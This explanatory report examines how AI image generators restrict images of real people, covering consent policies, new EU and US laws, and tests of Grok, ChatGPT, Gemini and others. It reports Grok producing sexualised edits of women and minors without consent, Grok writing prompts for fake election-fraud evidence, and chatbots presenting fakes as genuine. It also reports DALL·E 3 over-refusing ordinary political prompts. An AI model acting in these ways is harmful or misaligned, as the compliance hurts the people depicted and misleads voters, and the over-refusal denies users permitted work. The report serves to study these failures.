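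Provenance marks stay with the picture after it leaves the system. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks can help establish that an AI system made the picture, but not that the person in it agreed. A viewer who never checks for them may still take the picture for a photograph.

### Four hard cases

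#### Satire of a head of state

Suppose a cartoonist asks for a drawing of a named president asleep on a heap of unpaid bills. Civitai's rule prohibits it, as does any ban on named public figures. OpenAI's current rule allows it, because nobody would mistake the drawing for a photograph. A photorealistic version showing the president asleep at a summit might need consent, even if the user meant it as a joke. Midjourney could reject either version as offensive. The drawing might also be acceptable on a blog but not in an opponent's campaign leaflet, because OpenAI bans political campaigning.

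#### A historical scene

A teacher might want a realistic picture of Martin Luther King Jr. speaking in Washington in 1963. OpenAI relaxed its rule in 2025 partly to allow this kind of use. But a more realistic picture is easier to mistake for an archive photograph, and OpenAI's authenticity rule is meant to prevent that confusion. Google's policy addresses the problem more directly, prohibiting impersonation of the dead only when it is undisclosed and intended to deceive. Google also says it can make exceptions for educational and journalistic work. A clear caption would probably satisfy Google's policy, although a celebrity filter might still block the picture.

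#### A friend's holiday photo

Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, a user who wanted to replace the grey sky behind a friend in a beach photo needed her explicit consent, even though the edit would not change how she looked. OpenAI also advises users to make sure they have permission to use a person's likeness. The system cannot check for permission, so whether it allows the edit may depend on what else is in the photo. If a stranger's child was playing in the background, the 2025 classifier was designed to label the whole photo as showing a child, and OpenAI did not allow edits of such photos at launch. If the friend is wearing a bikini, Grok might refuse. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes xAI as saying it had blocked edits of real people in "revealing clothing", after users had made sexual images of women and children.

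#### An unnamed lookalike

A prompt for a weathered archaeologist with a fedora and a whip would pass a search for names, but the resulting picture may look very much like Harrison Ford. Civitai would remove it. A celebrity filter on the output might block it, while a rule against harmful images would allow it because it does Ford no obvious harm. A filter sensitive enough to catch every such resemblance would also block many invented faces, because plenty of people look a little like someone famous.

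### The laws that now apply

Legislators have concentrated on sexual images. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act targets publishing and hosting, so it puts little direct pressure on a company that only generates images.

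Companies may still go much further than a law requires. Civitai cited the Act when it removed all depictions of real people from its site, although most of the pictures affected were presumably not intimate. It also said payment companies had made the change a condition of further talks, so business partners can influence likeness rules as much as legislators do.

The European Union has gone further than the United States by banning AI systems that make such images. The ban took effect as planned on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system in the EU to generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the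 EU's AI Office enforce it, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

According to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, the ban applies to realistic images, audio and video of an identifiable person. Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous. Providers of editing tools must filter content, block prohibited requests and review reports of violations. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) adds that the ban covers services without sufficient protections, so a general image generator could break the law even if its terms of use prohibit such pictures.

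No check in the pipeline can confirm that a person has given consent of this kind. The simplest way for a provider to comply is therefore to block every realistic sexual image of an identifiable person, including images the person wants. Providers that already prohibit all pornography, such as Google and Midjourney, need to change little in their written rules, but they still have to show that their filters work.

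A provider can also adjust its restrictions to local law, so the same request can get different responses in different countries. In January 2026, X said Grok would stop generating images of real people in a state of undress where doing so is illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

An EU duty to label AI output also took full effect on 2 December. UA.News reports that providers must mark generated images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect, or face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The duty covers images that the ban on intimate imagery does not, such as a cartoon of a president or a retouched beach photo.

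Critics doubt that the EU's ban on nudify apps will be easy to enforce. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that it would make such images harder to create and push large companies to think more about protection. Entrevue adds that services hosted outside the EU remain a problem. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) describes a concern that victims may have to prove both that they are identifiable and that they did not consent. The researcher Silvia Semenzin argues that whoever made or shared the image should have to prove consent instead.

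On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photos, off their services. It also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

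## How well restrictions on images of real people hold

Researchers have two main ways to find out whether a likeness restriction works. They can collect pictures that users made with a tool, or they can send the same prompts to several tools and count how often each one complies. A collection shows what people do with a tool and how many others it may affect, but it misses refusals, because a refused request produces no picture. A controlled test records refusals and allows a comparison between products, but it can't show how often real users make such requests, because researchers choose the prompts.

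A harmful picture can also have different causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has no rule against the picture | A policy allows realistic pictures of politicians, and a user gets one | A new rule |
| The provider has a rule but doesn't enforce it | A policy prohibits undressing people in photos, but a user asks plainly and gets the picture | A filter, or training to refuse |
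| A user defeats the filter | The system refuses the plain request, but the user finds a way round the refusal | A stronger filter |

Only the last of these is a jailbreak. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns pictures that users got by asking plainly.

### What people made with Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has its own account on X, the social network owned by the same company. Users can tag the account under anyone's post, and it replies in public. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how, starting in late December 2025, users flooded the account with requests to alter photos of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis.

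*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an early analysis published on 5 January by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that the account made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Fifty-three per cent of the images showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 per cent of those people presented as women. Two per cent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, and 6 per cent showed public figures, about a third of them politicians. A rule that protected only public figures would therefore have covered few of the people affected.

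Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the account. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) calls these "requests", but the full report finds only that at least a quarter of them asked for an image. The rest included ordinary questions. About 95 per cent of the mentions were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. This fits the pattern of people altering strangers' photos, but people also reply to someone else's post when they ask Grok to check a claim in it.

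#### Limits of the sample and the labels

Bouchaud did not filter the images by content, so the sample is more informative than a collection of complaints. But it covers only eight days, at the peak of a trend for such edits, and Bouchaud makes no claim about Grok's use beyond the sample. He collected the data on 2 January, so any pictures that users or X had already deleted are presumably missing.

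Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, labelled the images, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the main proportions. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a figure of 53 per cent is about 10 percentage points either way, so the check supports only "about half". It could hardly test the 2 per cent figure, because 100 images would include only about two that Gemini had labelled as showing minors.

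Bouchaud therefore examined the images of apparent minors separately. These made up 2 per cent of the sample, or about 400 images, and 30 of them showed girls or young women in minimal attire. By this count, about 0.15 per cent of the sample sexualised children, not 2 per cent. The true number could be higher, because a model that estimates age from appearance will sometimes classify a teenager as an adult, and Bouchaud did not examine the images labelled as adults in the same way.

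#### Why 53 per cent is not a failure rate

The percentages describe the pictures that Grok made, so they depend on what users asked for as well as on what Grok refused. Suppose users request 10,000 bikini edits and Grok refuses 9,000. If it also makes 1,000 ordinary pictures, half of its output shows people in minimal attire. The proportion would be the same if users had requested only 1,000 bikini edits and Grok had refused none, even though the refusal rate for those edits would be zero instead of 90 per cent.

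Some of the pictures may also have been harmless, since some women may have asked for pictures of themselves in swimsuits and some of the people shown may not exist. The label "minimal attire" covers both these pictures and the abusive ones.

#### Estimates of the total

Conger and colleagues report that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives a figure of about 3 million sexualised images of all kinds from 29 December to 9 January, or about 190 a minute, including 23,000 that probably showed minors.

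Some later accounts make these estimates sound firmer than they are. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This presents an estimate of images likely to show minors as a minimum, and applies a legal term to all of them. Even half that number, generated in less than two weeks, would be a very great harm.

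Counts of requests give a better picture of what users wanted. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 requests, collected on 7 January, for abusive images. Women were the subject of 72 per cent, and 98 per cent of the requests about women were sexualised. Requests about men were less often sexual, and users frequently wanted to humiliate the men or turn them into ethnic caricatures. A rule limited to nudity would therefore miss some of the abuse. The figures don't show how common abuse was among all requests, because the centre looked only at abusive ones.

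### The restrictions of January 2026

On 9 January, X first limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users accounted for 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards. The limit did not stop those users from undressing people in images. According to Futurism (2026), the web version of Grok also continued to make such images for free.

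On 14 January, X announced a block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law reports that it applied to everyone on X, including premium subscribers, so it was a restriction on image content.

AI Forensics found that fewer than 10 per cent of the account's images showed minimal attire on 13 and 14 January, down from about half. The organisation took this as a sign that X had added some guardrails. But this share, like the 53 per cent figure, depends on what users request as well as what is refused, and most of those two days came before X announced the block. X may have switched it on early, but the limit to subscribers had also changed who was making requests, and some users may have stopped after several governments opened investigations.

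#### Tests after the announcement

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok through its app, its website and its account on X. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) states that on 15 January it was still "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes of real people with a free account. The testers avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers wouldn't know. The assessment gives no count of attempts or successes for these images, so it shows that Grok's restriction sometimes failed but not how often.

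*Grok still produces sexualized images*, published in the Irish Examiner, gives Reuters' account of a test of the Grok chatbot by nine reporters, six men and three women. The reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They gave it made-up scenarios in which the people were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

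| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

This is unusually strong evidence because the prompts ruled out consent. In 31 of the 45 successful first-round prompts, the reporters also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said they would use the picture to degrade the person. The requests were in plain language, so any system that checked the text could have refused them.

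The lower rate in the second round may not mean Grok had improved. If the true rate had stayed the same and the prompts were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Reuters could not determine whether the model or the policy had changed or the difference was random. X and xAI did not answer questions about it, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

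Grok failed to produce a sexualised image 24 times in the two rounds, but it returned a message that the request was inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave a generic error, didn't respond or produced a picture of someone else. Some of these may have been technical faults, so the true refusal rate could be lower than 24 in 98.

Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. If each received the 55 prompts of the first round, a product that complied with one in 20 would have had about a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one picture (1 − 0.95⁵⁵). This is good evidence that these products refused such plain requests far more reliably than Grok. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, and did not try to get round the refusals, so its test does not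 show how the four products handle either.

Protection may also have depended on the sex of the person in the photo. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a male reporter at The Verge asked Grok to remove his clothing from photos of himself. Grok did so in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which didn't require an account. One man's photos can't establish a difference between the sexes, and Reuters had obtained pictures of both. But if the developers built the filter mainly in response to the January complaints, it might well protect women better than men.

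### WIRED's comparison in June

The magazine WIRED examined Grok again in June 2026. It looked through hundreds of public links on Grok.com and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without the subjects' consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The subjects included celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

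WIRED then tried two of the prompts on other products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude rejected both. Gemini rejected one but answered the other with a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Google declined to comment.

Testing a product with two prompts can show that a failure is possible, as it did for Gemini, but gives almost no information about how often it happens. A product that answers half of all such prompts would still reject both a quarter of the time, and one that answers three in four would reject both about 6 per cent of the time (0.25²). Gemini answered one of the two, which is compatible with a true answer rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent.

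The choice of prompts also puts Grok at a disadvantage. WIRED took them from pictures that Grok had already made, so Grok's compliance was certain before the comparison began. Starting with prompts that had worked on Gemini could have made Gemini look worst. Reuters' larger test is much better evidence that Grok was more permissive than its rivals, although it dates from January.

Grok.com hides when a user made a picture, so some of the material WIRED collected may have been older than the January restrictions, although some links had appeared on X only days before. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums complained that Grok had become stricter. Henry Ajder, who has studied deepfakes for nearly a decade, said Grok still did not meet the standard of the other mainstream tools.

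X and xAI did not reply to WIRED's questions, but the pictures soon disappeared from Grok.com, and X took down posts linking to them for breaking its rules. This shows that the companies could act on abuse once someone pointed it out, but not that they could find it themselves.

### Missing rules, weak enforcement and defeated filters

Common Sense Media reports that X and xAI blamed the deepfakes on users' requests and on "adversarial hacking" of Grok. The published evidence fits this explanation poorly. AI Forensics found that users needed only simple requests, and Reuters' reporters did the same after the restrictions took effect. Most of the pictures from December and January were made when Grok had few safeguards to bypass.

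It is harder to say whether xAI lacked a rule or failed to enforce one. xAI had deliberately set a permissive rule for sexual images of invented adults. It introduced a "Spicy" mode for adult content in August 2025, and IBTimes UK quotes Elon Musk, who owns the company, as saying that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". X announced a specific block on bikini pictures of real adults only on 14 January, so the earlier pictures may reflect a missing rule as much as poor enforcement. On 28 December, the Grok account had called its sexualised images of two young girls a failure of its protections, but the chatbot wrote that post, so it is weak evidence of the company's policy.

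X said its January block would stop "the Grok account" from making these edits, and the account did produce far fewer of them. But Reuters tested the chatbot, for which X had promised further restrictions only in unspecified places where such pictures were illegal. Some of the 74 pictures may not have broken any rule that xAI had clearly applied to that product. Counting those as failed filtering would miss the more basic problem that one company had different rules for the same model depending on where it was used.

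By April, X's safety team had made the rule clear, saying after a report by NBC that it prohibited users from "using our tools to undress real people". Any such picture made on Grok.com after that statement would mean that the rule wasn't enforced or that a user got round a filter. WIRED found users who got round Grok's filters, but IBTimes UK describes this in connection with explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic. There is much less evidence that people get round the filters to undress real women than that, for several weeks, they could do it without getting round them.

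### What regulators have found

Within days of the first reports, authorities in France, the UK and California opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Few of the investigations have produced a finding yet.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law by launching the tool without "appropriate safeguards from the outset", according to IBTimes UK. xAI replied that technical updates now stopped users from altering clothing in photos and that it had added further checks for offending pictures on social networks. The commissioner was not persuaded because xAI had not shown that these measures worked. That standard is reasonable, and xAI could try to meet it by publishing refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts. The fall in such pictures on X is consistent with xAI's claim, but fewer requests could also explain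 it.

Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened its investigation into X on 12 January. In October it said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties to protect people from illegal content. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X has not, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before a final decision. The investigation covers how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X's moderators responded. A finding against X would therefore provide more evidence about the social network than about Grok's filters.

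Regulatory pressure has nevertheless changed the product. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, had stopped users in the UK from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content on the standalone chatbot. This is broader than a likeness restriction because it also covers invented people. It avoids the difficult question of consent, but it also blocks pictures that xAI's policy allows elsewhere.

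The European Commission announced its investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and the investigation was still open in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. AI Forensics notes that X's published risk assessment named generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not mention Grok. It also points to a gap in the law, because in January the Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and apps, where the more explicit material appeared.

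Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has. Outrage over Grok helped bring about the EU ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images, according to Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps*. The ban closes part of the gap because it applies to the AI system wherever people use it. But the older law already required X to consider such risks, and almost a year later there was still no decision on whether X had.

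Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of her, and a class action followed in California in March. IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX told prospective investors in a May filing that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok. The company also warned in the filing that Grok's more permissive modes carried a heightened risk of non-consensual imagery.

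### Public figures and political images

Tests of pictures of public figures are harder to interpret because the major providers now allow many such pictures. Providers allowed fewer in 2024, when OpenAI still prohibited them, but NPR (2024) found that X's new generator would depict Donald Trump and Kamala Harris holding firearms. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four generators, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus, had produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of tests with 40 prompts. Policies have changed since then, so that rate does not show how current products perform.

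#### Celebrities across 14 generators

The largest recent comparison comes from Sony's AI research group. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 image generators with 1,809 prompts for celebrities, fictional characters and company logos (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). The 414 celebrity prompts covered actors, musicians, artists and entrepreneurs. Each subject had nine prompts, which implies 46 people. Some prompts named the subject, while others only described it.

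Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80 per cent of the prompts that named their subject. Nearly all the prompts they accepted were for logos, so they refused almost every request for a named celebrity or character. Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1 per cent of all prompts, and three open-weight models refused none. Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5 per cent of prompts in only one category, superheroes and villains.

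Google's low refusal rate is surprising, given its filter for photorealistic celebrities, but the simplest prompts asked only for "a depiction" and may not have triggered it. Refusal rates in this test mainly show what each provider chooses to refuse. They do not measure how well a provider enforces its policy, because a harmless picture of an actor breaks no rule at Google or OpenAI.

The generated pictures also did not always show a recognisable celebrity. In an illustrative set of 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig, the generators refused seven, produced a recognisable celebrity in 19, and produced nobody the grader recognised in the other 30. Hoag and colleagues suggest that some of their descriptions were too generic, and that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output. If developers did either, a provider can restrict likenesses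 without refusing requests, and a refusal rate would not measure that restriction.

The grader was another AI model, and its errors limit what these figures can show. It was right on 67.7 per cent of 14,809 images that people had labelled, compared with the 53.5 per cent it would have got right by always answering "no". The refusal rates are more reliable because they come from the providers' error codes, though those codes identify the reason only as content moderation.

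#### Political subjects

Refusals of political pictures can vary with language and country. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compared OpenAI's older DALL·E 3 with Google's Imagen 3 on a range of subjects. Imagen 3 produced a picture for every prompt, while DALL·E 3 refused some, mainly political ones, at rates that differed widely by language and country.

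| Language and country of the political prompts | Share DALL·E 3 refused |
|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese, China | 72% |
| Traditional Chinese, Taiwan | 66% |
| Ukrainian, Ukraine | 52% |
| Russian, Russia | 50% |
| English-speaking countries | Under 17% |

These are firm refusals, because the researchers counted a prompt as refused only if every attempt failed, with up to 25 attempts per prompt. The prompts concerned political topics rather than named politicians, so the rates don't measure a restriction on likenesses. But they suggest that a user in Taipei could have had far more trouble illustrating an ordinary political subject than a user in London, which looks more like over-refusal than protection.

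In other tests, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, got Google's Nano Banana Pro to produce realistic pictures of television broadcasts that never happened. One showed a fake CNN report claiming that a study had proved that vaccines cause autism. NewsGuard also found that public figures were "not off limits". These results cover only one product, so they can't be used to rank it against others.

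The Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, tested several products before the 2026 midterm elections. Lawrence Norden of the center described the results to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most declined because the material would deceive people, but Grok wrote them. In one run, its response included a statement that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Norden believes Grok was relying on the published instructions that xAI gives it. If he is right, Grok complied because xAI had never set a rule against such requests, rather than because a filter failed.

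The other chatbots' refusals offered limited protection, because such prompts then produced at least some deceptive pictures in every image tool the team used. Some tools added government seals or real officials that nobody had asked for. Norden didn't give each tool's success rate, so readers can't tell which one restricted these pictures best.

The team also asked the chatbots whether pictures were AI-generated, and Norden called them "terrible" at telling. The chatbots often described fakes as genuine, including ones they had made themselves, and sometimes credited them to real photographers. A voter who asks a chatbot about a doubtful picture may therefore become more convinced that it is real.
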